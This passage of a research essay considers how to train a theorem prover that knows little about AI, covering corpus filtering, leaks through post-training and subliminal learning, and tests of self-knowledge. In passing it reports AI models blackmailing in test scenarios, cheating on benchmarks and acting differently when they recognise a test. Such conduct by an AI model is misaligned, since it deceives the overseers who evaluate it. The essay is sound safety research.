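Later training brought in further modern influence. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues first trained it on examples made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers and trained talkie towards higher ratings, which rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this shaped talkie's behaviour in ways that don't belong to 1930.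 After similar training, the earlier version had started to write like a web listicle. A prover trained on whether Lean accepts its proofs doesn't need a language model to rate its answers.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap with a smaller model, TypewriterLM, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. In its conversation training, each answer could contain only words from a particular old source, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". A program rejected every answer that broke this rule. Modern models were still involved, because Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers and a language model chose which examples to keep.

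The date filter was strict, but TypewriterLM could still output the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of reports on American mineral resources. The library catalogue dated the whole series to 1882, when it began, so volumes from after 1913 passed the filter. An earlier version of the model could produce information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the journal of the House of Representatives was likewise dated to 1789, when it began.

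They then asked several historical models about 1,744 events from before and after each model's cutoff. Among the conversational versions of TypewriterLM, the one that recalled most showed some real knowledge of 0.6% of the later events, while talkie showed some of 0.9%. Under a stricter standard, which also required the right year, TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the earlier events and talkie 34.5%. A model that recalls little of its training text will also fail to name most later events, so that failure proves little. Any test of a filtered prover's ignorance therefore needs some questions that the prover should be able to answer.

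TypewriterLM has no matching model trained on modern text, so nobody can say how much its cutoff reduced its ability. It scored 43.3% on the school science questions of ARC-Easy, while talkie scored 55.8% and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 77.4%. The language of the tests may explain part of such gaps. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a benchmark of everyday situations in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose about four points and Qwen3-4B's fell twelve. A pair of provers would avoid this problem because the language of Lean statements wouldn't favor either one.

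### What carries over to a prover

The table compares the studies by what they removed. The first column also gives the size of the largest model trained on the filtered text.

| Text removed | Share removed | What the model lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of AI (6.9 billion) | 9.30% of pretraining data | Most discussion, but not basic knowledge of AI | Average 0.48 against 0.49, arithmetic 0.35 in both |
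| Dangerous biology (6.9 billion) | 8.42% of pretraining documents | Everything above chance on fill-in-the-blank questions | General benchmarks |
| Weapons information (size not given) | Not reported | A third of its advantage over guessing | Prose, code and science, with mathematics unclear |
| Medicine, by token (1.8 billion) | 3% to 50% in trials with smaller models | Nearly all medical exam ability | Most sciences, with a slight loss in biology |
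| Viral proteins (3 billion) | All known viral proteins | Much of its skill on viruses, very unevenly | Skill on other proteins |
| Text after 1930 (13 billion) | Everything later, apart from leaks | Most later facts, nearly all coding | Numeracy and language understanding |
| Text after 1913 (7.24 billion) | Everything later, apart from leaks | Most later facts | Unknown, as it has no twin |

Developers can generally remove a subject from a corpus without making the model noticeably worse at unrelated things, and running the whole filter takes little compute. If proving theorems has nothing to do with AI, the same should be true for a prover.

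But the losses that did appear were in neighbouring subjects. Removing medical text made models worse at biology, and a strict filter for weapons made them worse at chemistry and biology. The neighbours of AI include branches of mathematics such as probability and optimisation. A small loss in these can go unnoticed in an ordinary language model, because they make up a small part of what people test it on. They would make up more of a prover's tests, and an average over seven general benchmarks doesn't show how large the loss would be.

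The studies also targeted topics that are mostly covered in documents devoted to them, such as virology. Mathematical text often mentions AI only in passing, so a method that worked by filtering whole documents may suit a prover badly. The token filter is the best evidence that this problem can be avoided.

None of the experiments tried to remove a model's belief about what it is. Tice and colleagues came closest, but they told their models that they were AI assistants before asking them anything. These results don't show whether a model that has read almost nothing about AI would ever come to think of itself as an AI.

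Filtered knowledge is easy to restore, which is a weakness in a safeguard but would make it cheaper to find out why a filtered prover was weaker than its unfiltered twin. Instead of repeating the pretraining with some of the removed text put back, the experimenters could briefly train one copy of the prover on the removed mathematics and another on the rest of the removed text. Judging by the protein models, each attempt might cost less than $100. Brief retraining might not repair a loss that built up throughout pretraining, so if neither copy recovered, the experimenters would still have to train another prover from scratch.

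## Building and checking the filter

If a page about divisibility contains one sentence about ChatGPT, the filter should remove that sentence and leave the page useful. It should do this across millions of pages. Its builders would work in rounds. They would write down what should be removed, label a sample by hand, search the corpus with a word list, which takes little compute, and send doubtful passages to a trained classifier. They would then handle the passages it flags, measure how much unwanted text remains, correct the weakest step, and repeat the process.

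### From a written policy to a classifier

Writing the removal policy comes first, because without one, two people labelling the same page will disagree about what to remove. Rathi and Radford wrote a policy for medicine that listed what counted as medical, such as symptoms, medical devices and virology, and what did not, such as everyday references to parts of the body. A policy for the prover would target AI systems, machine learning, AI companies, and any sentence that describes its reader or writer in a way that is true of the prover. It would exempt a geometric line named AI, Gödel's sentence and the mathematician's "we".

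Text about older automated provers is hard to filter. A 1990s account of a program that searched for proofs may not mention machine learning, yet it describes the prover being trained better than most articles about chatbots do. The policy should be to remove such accounts but keep the theorems that the programs proved.

Two people would then label the same few thousand passages independently. Frequent disagreement usually means that the policy needs another line. The passages should come from the mathematical corpus itself. Tice and colleagues took most of their labelled documents from web pages with science-fiction terms and from writing on AI safety, which suited their purpose. Such a sample would contain few of the mentions of AI found in mathematical writing, such as a note after a lemma thanking Claude.

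*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Datakit, an open pipeline that removes duplicates, sorts documents into 40 topics and deletes any document that shares a run of 13 words with a benchmark. The filter's builders could label a sample from each topic and use the 13-word search to find other copies of any passage a labeller flags.

The word list is fast because it needs only ordinary processors. O'Brien and colleagues required two matches from a list of about 6,000 terms. For the prover, one match should be enough, since an acknowledgement may contain only one AI term. The list can also be broad, because a match only sends the passage on for a second check.

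The classifier has to judge each word by the text on both sides of it. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which may be a medical or a computer security term, and "kernel" would be as ambiguous here. They combined two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and the pair beat a larger general-purpose model. They also trained the classifier on labels for whole sentences, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse than those built from labels for single words. Labelling sentences instead of words would save the builders a lot of work.

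At this scale, the classifier could process all of the text. Classification takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six. A classifier with 400 million parameters would therefore use about 13% as much computation as pretraining a billion-parameter prover on the same text. This would cost well under $50 for NanoProof's 10 billion tokens and roughly $1,000 for AlphaProof's 300 billion.

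In a two-stage filter, a passage that the word list misses never reaches the classifier. If each stage catches 99% of what it receives, the two together catch about 98%. If the classifier instead reads the whole corpus, the word list becomes a second detector, and the builders can review whatever either one flags.

### What to do with a flagged passage

Take this invented proof from a homework forum:

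> Let n be odd, so n = 2k + 1. ChatGPT suggested squaring both sides, which gives n² = 4(k² + k) + 1. Since k² + k is even, n² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8.

The builders have four options, and each does something different to the argument.

| Action | What it saves | What it does to this proof | Mentions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the document | Labour, and it leaves no gap in a text | Loses the proof and the rest of the page | Articles about AI |
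| Drop the passage | The rest of the page | Deletes the formula that the last sentence relies on | Acknowledgements, chatbot disclaimers, code comments |
| Mask the tokens in training | The whole argument, as context | Leaves it complete, including the word "ChatGPT" | Doubtful passages with valuable mathematics |
| Rewrite the passage | The argument and the formula | "Squaring both sides gives n² = 4(k² + k) + 1" | Mentions inside a proof step, theorems stated for neural networks |

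A prover that trains on many proofs with missing middles may learn that a proof can skip the steps between its first line and its last. If a mention of AI or of the prover appears in the middle of a proof, it would be safer to drop the whole proof than only the sentence containing the mention.

Masking keeps the proof intact but hides very little, because the masked words remain in the network's input. If "ChatGPT" tends to come before a suggested step, the network can lower its error by learning this pattern, which is information about ChatGPT.

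Replacing the words with a placeholder prevents this, but after enough sentences like "We thank [blank] for suggesting the last step", the prover could learn that something without a name suggests proof steps. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered text could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. They think the models learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. A filtered prover might similarly learn to recognise AI as a blank, though it would not learn from this what belonged there.

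Deleting whole sentences leaves a less obvious gap than a placeholder does. If the builders must use placeholders, they could also replace some randomly chosen harmless words with them, so that a blank no longer indicates a mention of AI. The unfiltered twin would need the same random blanks.

Rewriting does the least harm to the mathematics, but with millions of passages to rewrite, a chat model would probably have to do it. The model may add an opening remark about having rewritten the text, or replace "ChatGPT" with "an automated assistant", which still mentions an AI system. Even a faithful rewrite has a chatbot's phrasing, so the prover would learn from text that an AI system wrote to remove mentions of AI systems. Luo and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their model of 1913. They argue that asking a modern model to imitate old prose is not enough, because its word choice still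 reflects modern text.

A stricter form of rewriting would allow the chat model only to delete text. A program would compare the result with the original, much as Luo and colleagues checked answers against old sources, and reject it if any word or formula was new or out of order. The forum proof passes, because deleting "ChatGPT suggested" and "which" is enough. A theorem about neural networks would fail, and a person would have to restate or drop it.

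### What 99% recall leaves behind

For illustration, if the corpus has 10 billion tokens and 5% of them, or 500 million, belong to text the policy targets, a filter with 99% recall catches 495 million and leaves 5 million, about as much text as forty novels. The targeted share may well be lower in school mathematics.

Precision then determines how much good text the filter removes by mistake. At 90% precision, the 495 million targeted tokens the filter catches are nine tenths of everything it flags, so it flags 550 million tokens, of which 55 million are good. In general, the loss of good text is T × R × (1 − P) / P, where T is the amount of targeted text, R is the recall and P is the precision.

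Recall and precision trade off because a classifier gives each passage a score and the builders choose the score at which removal starts. A lower threshold removes more targeted passages but also more untargeted ones. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Targeted tokens left | Good tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 98% | 100 million | 8 million |
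| Moderate | 95% | 90% | 25 million | 53 million |
| Strict | 99% | 60% | 5 million | 330 million |
| Very strict | 99.9% | 20% | 0.5 million | 2 billion |

Tightening the filter from moderate to strict removes about 14 good tokens for each additional targeted token. Tightening it from strict to very strict removes about 370 for each one, and the very strict filter removes a fifth of the good text in total.

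O'Brien and colleagues concluded from their experiments that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That may not hold for a prover. NanoProof's source collection has about 52 billion tokens, so replacing 330 million would be easy, but the text removed by mistake would mostly be about probability, optimisation and other subjects close to machine learning. If the filter removes most of the good text on one of these subjects, adding text about an unrelated one, such as geometry, will not make up for it.

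Precision also falls when the targeted text is rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the targeted text and wrongly flags 1% of the good text. If 5% of the corpus is targeted, precision is 84%. If only 0.5% is targeted, the same filter's precision is 33%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues met this problem when searching for mathematics in Common Crawl, where it makes up less than 1% of the text. They report that attempts to raise recall drastically reduced precision.

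A filter with 99% recall by tokens may also miss many short mentions. Imagine that 490 million of the targeted tokens are in 300,000 articles about AI, and the other 10 million are in 200,000 passing mentions of 50 tokens each. A filter that catches every article and half of the passing mentions has 99% recall by tokens but misses 100,000 mentions. Many of these would be acknowledgements and remarks about AI systems writing proofs, which are the mentions most relevant to a prover. The builders should therefore report recall by mention as well as by token, and separately for long articles and passing mentions.

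### Cutting the corpus by date

The builders could avoid much of this work by using only text from before a certain date. A cutoff in October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, would remove nearly all discussion of modern chatbots with almost no effort. They would still need a filter, because people had been writing about machine learning and neural networks for decades, and both terms were among the most common matches for the word list that Tice and colleagues used. But the filter would have less to catch, and much less of the text it missed would be about systems that write proofs.

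A date cutoff would remove most of the usable Lean text. According to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), Lean 3 came out in early 2017, and Mathlib then grew from 15,000 lines to 140,000 in two years. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) reports just over 170,000 lines in May 2020, and the library now has about 2 million. According to *Growing mathlib*, volunteers began the main work of moving Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4 in October or November 2022 and took ten months to port roughly a million lines. Lean 4 cannot run Lean 3 code, so an October 2022 cutoff would leave almost no usable Mathlib.

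| Cutoff | Text about AI that it avoids | Mathlib text that it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | Nearly everything about the current type of language model | None |
| Mid-May 2020 | GPT-3 and everything later | About 170,000 lines, in Lean 3 |
| October 2022 | ChatGPT and everything later | About a million lines, nearly all in Lean 3 |
| Summer 2023 | Only what people wrote after ChatGPT's first months | About a million lines, in Lean 4 |

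The sensible compromise is to end the prose at October 2022 and take the Lean proofs from the current Mathlib, reduced to goals and tactics as in NanoProof. The cutoff would remove about two years of web pages, which hardly matters for competition problems. A prover for research mathematics would already miss four years of new definitions and methods, and more each year.

Dating the prose takes some care. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese books written before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method classed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, as ancient because his surname is also the name of a dynasty that ended in 557. The resulting corpus had little text from after 1644, but it included scattered material from as late as the twentieth century.

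Web pages are easier to date because Common Crawl dates its snapshots, and a page captured in 2021 must have existed by then. The builders should use the text from that capture, since people may have added comments to the page later. Phi-4 cleaned NanoProof's pages after their capture, so a program should also flag any AI term that appears only in the cleaned version.

The filtered prover and its unfiltered twin would need the same date cutoff, because otherwise the filtered prover would also lack two years of mathematics. But the unfiltered twin's training data would then contain almost nothing about ChatGPT either, which would weaken the contrast between them. A date cutoff is therefore more useful for building a prover with little knowledge of AI than for measuring how much performance the prover loses without that knowledge.

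### The tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, using a vocabulary built from text that its makers chose and the filter doesn't cover. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) describes the usual method, in which a program counts neighbouring pieces of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. The order of these merges reveals a good deal about the text used to build the vocabulary.

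Some of the information in a tokenizer is surprisingly specific. *From Where Words Come* (2026) describes a tokenizer for computer code whose first 5,000 merges included "PHPFHIR", which occurred in only one project, and "chordie", from a collection of guitar tools. A tokenizer made from recent web text could easily have a token for "ChatGPT".

A token for "ChatGPT" in the tokenizer's vocabulary would leak little about AI. The network receives each token as a number, without its spelling, and learns what the number means only from training. If the filter has removed every "ChatGPT" from the training text, the token stays meaningless. For NanoProof, Kripner and Straka used GPT-2's tokenizer and added tokens for symbols that occur at least 1,000 times in Mathlib. The GPT-2 vocabulary dates from 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT.

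Training a new tokenizer on the filtered corpus would still be worthwhile, because it takes little compute and removes the doubt. Luo and colleagues did this to keep modern words out of their 1913 model. The new vocabulary should be about as good as one made from the full corpus. In *How Much is Enough?* (2025), with two of the three methods tested, tokenizers trained on about a fifth of a 900-gigabyte collection shared over 90% of their vocabulary with one trained on all of it. Both twins should use the new tokenizer, so that it doesn't become another difference between them.

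### Checking what remains

Measuring recall by hand takes a lot of labelling. In the strict setting above, about one token in 2,000 of the filtered corpus is still targeted. If the builders read 10,000 random passages of equal length, they should find about five targeted ones, but they could easily find two or ten by chance, which would give recall estimates of 99.6% and 98.2% respectively.

The builders could check more text from risky places, such as recent forum threads, pages about mathematical software and passages that the classifier almost flagged. They would find more mistakes per hour this way, but they couldn't use the results to estimate the overall error rate. Liu checked 150 books, choosing 90 of them from the groups most likely to contain errors. The check found one probable mistake and one doubtful case, and led to a new rule, but Liu points out that such a sample can't support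 reliable conclusions about the rest of the corpus. The builders need two samples from each source, a risky one for improving the filter and a random one that they leave alone until the end.

Word searches can mislead in a similar way. Liu first searched the cleaned corpus for the words that the cleaning rules used. One late emperor's reign name had fallen from 2,633 occurrences to none, but this showed only that the rules had run. Liu then searched for other words and found prefaces from the 1840s, at least four whole books that were apparently too late for the corpus, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic.

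Before writing the filter's word list, the prover's builders can collect AI terms, such as product names and stock phrases like "as of my last update", and set aside a random fifth for testing. If the held-back terms are still common in the filtered text, the list and the classifier are catching particular words rather than text about AI in general.

The last check is to train one small model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text. With 100 million parameters, each would take about a tenth as much compute to pretrain as NanoProof. Models this small answer direct questions badly, so it is better to compare the probabilities they assign to different continuations. For example, a question can test whether a model gives "word" a higher probability than "planet" after "A language model predicts the next". A question is useful only if the model trained on unfiltered text gets it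 right.

Good results on this check would still be weak evidence. Liu measured how improbable accounts of events after 1840 were under the models, compared with a modern model. The measure changed clearly when Liu added later records amounting to 2.7% of the text. But none of Liu's tests on the model revealed the four late books that the word search had found, which made up 0.05% of the corpus. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, that share would be 5 million tokens.

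The builders can find out how small a leak their test would detect by inventing a few facts about a fictional AI company. They would insert these facts 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times into separate copies of the filtered text, then train a small model on each copy. If the model learns the facts only at 10,000 mentions, the test could miss a few thousand real mentions left in the text. A larger prover would probably need fewer mentions to learn the same facts, so the builders should keep filtering until the number of real mentions is well below the number the small model needed.

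## Keeping the prover ignorant after pretraining, and testing that it is

Filtering the pretraining corpus does not affect the text used in post-training. That text includes formal statements, proofs, Lean's output, and sometimes pages of reasoning in English. AI systems write much of this text, and some of it is about AI systems.

### Leaks in the later stages of training

Formal statements are the easiest source to clean. In Kripner and Straka's NanoProof, the network never receives comments or theorem names, so renaming the hypotheses is enough and takes almost no effort.

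A prover that writes whole proofs may learn from finished Lean files, many of them written by other models. A program can strip the comments and rename everything in these files too, which leaves bare Lean. A more cautious approach is to train only on human proofs and the prover's own, as NanoProof does. This slows early training, because the prover has to find proofs that a stronger model could have supplied.

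Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, are the most dangerous source. Engels and Nanda compared two sets of answers to 10,000 general prompts, one from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from the open reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. On 2,327 of the prompts, an automated rater found that at least one of the two answers mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Mathematical prompts probably produce fewer such remarks, but even a few thousand would teach a prover that the writer of a proof can be a machine being tested.

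The safest remedy is to take no traces from chat models. The prover would first imitate worked, human-written solutions from the filtered corpus, then improve through reinforcement learning. This could produce a weaker prover, because published solutions leave out the false starts and corrections that make traces useful. Nobody has measured how much weaker it would be.

Prompts are a smaller problem. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant skilled in Lean" reveals the main fact the filter was meant to hide, but a prover trained from scratch doesn't need English instructions, since a fixed symbol can trigger a proof. The prover then can't follow written requests, which hardly matters if its users only want proofs of formal statements.

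Lean's error messages also contain clues. When a tactic runs for too long, Lean reports that it has reached the maximum number of "heartbeats", its unit of work, and other messages mention memory. A prover that repairs its failed proofs would read these messages. The experimenters could replace them all with one symbol meaning "limit exceeded" and keep the mathematical messages, such as those about mismatched types. The prover would lose some detail about which step was slow.

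NanoProof's search discards failed tactics, so its network never receives their error messages. The network may still learn something about Lean's limits, because reinforcement learning rewards only tactics that finish in time. Like the critic's estimates, this information would come from proof attempts, so filtering the training text can't remove it.

### Why deleting suspect examples may not be enough

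In June 2026, Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether deleting training examples that show an unwanted trait keeps a model from learning it. They studied supervised fine-tuning, a stage after pretraining in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts several times, each time with answers from a different teacher.

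One trait Engels and Nanda tracked was date confusion, in which a model doubts that the year is really 2026. The student showed this trait after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not after training on the open models' answers. Engels and Nanda identified the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the open models' answers removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail in an artificial test scenario, where the important prompts were 540 that led to role-play.

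They began with seven possible explanations and did not settle on one. Their general account is that related behaviour in the remaining answers makes up for the removed answers. The replacement answers presumably work better because they show the student what to do instead.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Arthur Conmy, 2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with open models. Training on a Gemma model's answers raised the student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts, out of 20,000, left the rate at 26%. When a better-behaved model rewrote the answers to those prompts instead, the rate fell to 8.7%.

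In another of Conmy's experiments, the teacher was a Qwen model that often denied documented facts embarrassing to the Chinese government. A classifier found only four answers in 20,000 that touched on sensitive Chinese topics. Conmy removed those, but the student trained on the rest still denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before training.

Replacing suspect traces is the remedy that works best, but it requires a teacher without the unwanted trait, and no strong reasoning model is ignorant of AI. The experimenters would therefore have to use human solutions or the filtered prover's own work as replacements.

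A prover trained from scratch may avoid the worst of this. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee scored 25,000 fine-tuning examples for their likely contribution to habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% mostly reduced these habits no more than removing examples at random did. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests. Several habits appeared even when the model trained only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned a chatbot's manner before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only brought it out.

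Two of their other results fit this explanation. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of the model, which had seen less chatbot-like text. In another test, they introduced the cause of the misalignment themselves by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A language-model judge flagged 97% of the risky examples, and removing everything it flagged cut the rate of misaligned answers from 19% to zero. A prover that has never read a chatbot's answers would not have learned this manner, so these failures mainly support filtering from the first stage of training.

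According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, not from reinforcement learning. If provers are similar, NanoProof's long final stage of reinforcement learning is less of a worry than a short stage of supervised fine-tuning would be.

A model's identity may be easier to filter out than the tendencies that most of these experiments studied. Conmy trained a Qwen model on a Gemma model's answers, and the Qwen model began to identify itself as Gemma and write unusually gloomy replies. Conmy then removed every answer that contained any of six names, such as "google" or "gemma", and retrained. The retrained model no longer identified itself as Gemma, but its replies were just as gloomy. This is encouraging for the prover experiment, although Conmy did not report whether the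 retrained model still called itself an AI.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model through text unrelated to that trait. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher that preferred a certain animal write training data, then filtered out every reference to the animal. In one version, the data consisted only of sequences of numbers. The student still picked up the preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves it towards the teacher in general. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

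A prover trained from scratch starts from its own random weights, so it shares no starting model with any outside teacher. According to the original account, proofs written by Qwen or Gemini could not pass traits to it in this way.

Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared start makes transfer much stronger in some models but is not necessary. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows how often runs succeeded and, in successful runs, the median increase in that probability over a matched control. Pythia and OLMo are families of open models.

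| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Corpus, but neither starting weights nor data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Everything (OLMo) | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights, but not the corpus (OLMo) | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Neither starting weights nor corpus (OLMo) | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Neither design nor starting weights (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

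Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text. A developer would probably stop training before that point.

Transfer was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage. The experimenters should therefore never train the prover on a chat model's probabilities. A new tokenizer would make this hard to do by accident, because the method works only on tokens that both models share.

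Rewriting a teacher's output to hide its habits is only a partial defence. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), evening out one visible statistic in the teachers' numbers did not detectably reduce the transfer, but banning a wide range of visible features cut the transfer to 26% of its original size.

A less obvious risk is that the filtered prover could learn from its twin. The experimenters may want to start both from the same random weights, to reduce chance differences between them. If they then pooled the twins' proofs, the filtered prover would be learning from a model that shared its starting weights and had been trained on text about AI. The OLMo models with the same starting weights and different corpora are the nearest comparison, and transfer between them was weak. Keeping the two stores of proofs separate avoids the risk and has no drawback.

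I doubt that a prover could learn about AI from bare proofs. The preferences in these experiments are small shifts among words that the student already knows, and a prover with no concept of a language model has nothing to shift. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that students taken from very early in pretraining acquired almost no preference, even from teachers that passed it on strongly to more developed students. But they tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, so we don't yet know whether facts can be passed on this way.

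### The Situational Awareness Dataset and its successors

After post-training, NanoProof responds to any input with a tactic or a number. If someone asked it whether it was an AI, it might output `norm_num`. That would show only that it cannot hold a conversation, so the experimenters need tests that don't depend on answers in English.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Me, Myself, and AI*, is a natural template for the questions. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, which test what a language model knows about itself and its circumstances. In an example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the model must respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. All 16 models that Laine and colleagues tested did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below people on some tasks.

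Chat models scored higher on the dataset than the pretrained models they came from, but no higher on general knowledge. Much of the score therefore seems to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Neither twin prover would get that training, so even the unfiltered one might score poorly on the original questions.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest successor, with 14,381 items. It tested 18 models, which scored from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest. On a shorter version, the best model scored 66.8 and the best human group, a dozen engineers, averaged 66.7. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's best would do. The total also includes theory of mind and cultural norms, which are irrelevant to a prover. Of the benchmark's fifteen parts, the three worth adapting are those that take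 their questions from the older dataset.

Newer evidence comes from frontier models. In November 2026 the blogger peralice added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's readouts of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model classified the readouts as linking awareness of a test to a choice Mythos 5.2 made.

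All of these tests can mistake one thing for another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a public benchmark because it memorised it, or describe itself in a phrase it learned by rote. For a prover, some of the question types measure nothing that the filter could change:

| Question type in the older dataset | Version for a prover | What a pass would show |
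|---|---|---|
| State a fact about language models | Compare the probabilities of a true and a false ending | Text about AI got through, or the prover inferred the fact |
| Follow an instruction that depends on being an AI | Compare "program" and "student" after "The writer of this proof is a" | Possibly a belief that programs write proofs, but not that the prover is one |
| Tell a test from real use | Look for the difference in its internal activity on test and practice problems | Often just that the two sets of problems differ |
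| Recognise its own writing | Compare the probabilities it gives to its own proofs and to other people's | Nothing, since any language model tends to find its own output likely |
| Predict its own behaviour | Compare the critic's estimates with the proofs it finds | That practice taught it about its own ability |

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) extends the last type by asking language models to estimate aspects of their own responses. It would be a poor test of the filter for the same reason.

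### Sentence completion

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, even those it never outputs. The experimenters can therefore give both provers the start of a sentence and compare the probabilities each assigns to a true ending and a false one.

The raw probabilities are misleading, because a filter that removes text about AI also makes words such as "program" rarer in the corpus. Tang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by also measuring the animal's probability after unrelated prompts, where its name would be out of place. The provers' score could include the same correction:

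score = log [p(true | prompt) / p(true | neutral)] − log [p(false | prompt) / p(false | neutral)]

For example, the prompt "A chatbot is a kind of" could have "program" as its true ending and "dictionary" as its false one. If the filtered prover makes both words twice as likely as they are after a neutral prompt, its score is log 1, or zero, which gives no evidence that it has learned what a chatbot is. If the unfiltered twin makes "program" twenty times as likely and "dictionary" twice as likely, its score is log 10, or about 2.3.

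With 500 such questions, a prover with no information about the filtered subjects should get a positive score on about half, give or take 4 percentage points. With 2,000 questions, the margin falls to about 2 points. The control questions could cover a subject that the filter didn't remove, such as astronomy. If the filtered prover fails those as well, it has probably lost the ability to complete sentences.

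The provers will probably lose their English by the end of training, since NanoProof trains only on Lean after pretraining. The experimenters should therefore run the test after each stage. Before the later tests, they could also briefly train a copy of each prover on filtered prose, to restore its English without teaching it anything about AI.

Sentence completion is good at detecting facts that the corpus stated often and in similar words. It can miss a fact that the prover learned only in an unusual form, such as from comments in Lean files, and it provides little evidence of whether the prover applies the fact to itself.

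### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Rosser and Lee's version averages the activity over a document to get a list of numbers h, subtracts the average μ over all documents, and measures how far the result points in a chosen direction w:

score = w · (h − μ)

They found w by training on examples with and without the habit they were studying. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) addresses a question closer to this one, using probes to check whether a model's activity reveals that it recognises a test.

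A probe can find information that never affects the prover's output, which makes it useful for a system that outputs only tactics. But probes easily give false positives. A probe trained to separate passages about chatbots from passages about calculators would probably succeed on a filtered prover even if the prover didn't know what a chatbot was, because the passages use different words, some of them unfamiliar to the prover.

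A better probe would look for a relation that the words alone do not reveal. The passages could describe invented programs, half of which work like language models and half like ordinary calculators, with the same vocabulary in both halves. If the probe separated the two kinds of program in the unfiltered twin but not in the filtered prover, that would suggest a real difference in knowledge. Each prover would need its own probe, since two networks trained on different text rarely store the same information in the same place. The experimenters should also try the probe on an untrained network, to find out how much it can do without any knowledge in the network.

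A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

### The relearning test

The experimenters can also measure how much text about AI the filtered prover needs to match the unfiltered one on the sentence-completion test. They would train copies of the filtered prover on 10,000 tokens of such text, 100,000, a million and so on, and repeat the test on each copy. If a very small amount is enough, the filtered prover probably already had the knowledge and the training only made it accessible. If it needs tens of millions of tokens, it was probably learning the subject for the first time.

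Training a prover of NanoProof's size on even 300 million tokens would take only about four A100-hours, or $8 at the price assumed earlier. This is consistent with earlier filtering studies, in which models relearned filtered material with little training.

A prover that learns about AI quickly could be mistaken for one that had already learned about it. To check for this, the experimenters could also teach both provers about something absent from both corpora, such as the institutions of an invented country, and measure how many tokens that takes. They should also train the provers on half of the facts about AI and test them on the other half. If the filtered prover improves on facts that the new text never mentioned, such as which company made which model, it must have learned those facts earlier.

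This is the most convincing of the three tests for hidden knowledge because it does not depend on finding the right phrase or the right direction in the network. But it changes the prover, so it can only be done on copies. It also can't distinguish knowledge that leaked through the filter from knowledge the prover inferred.

### Never told, or unable to work it out

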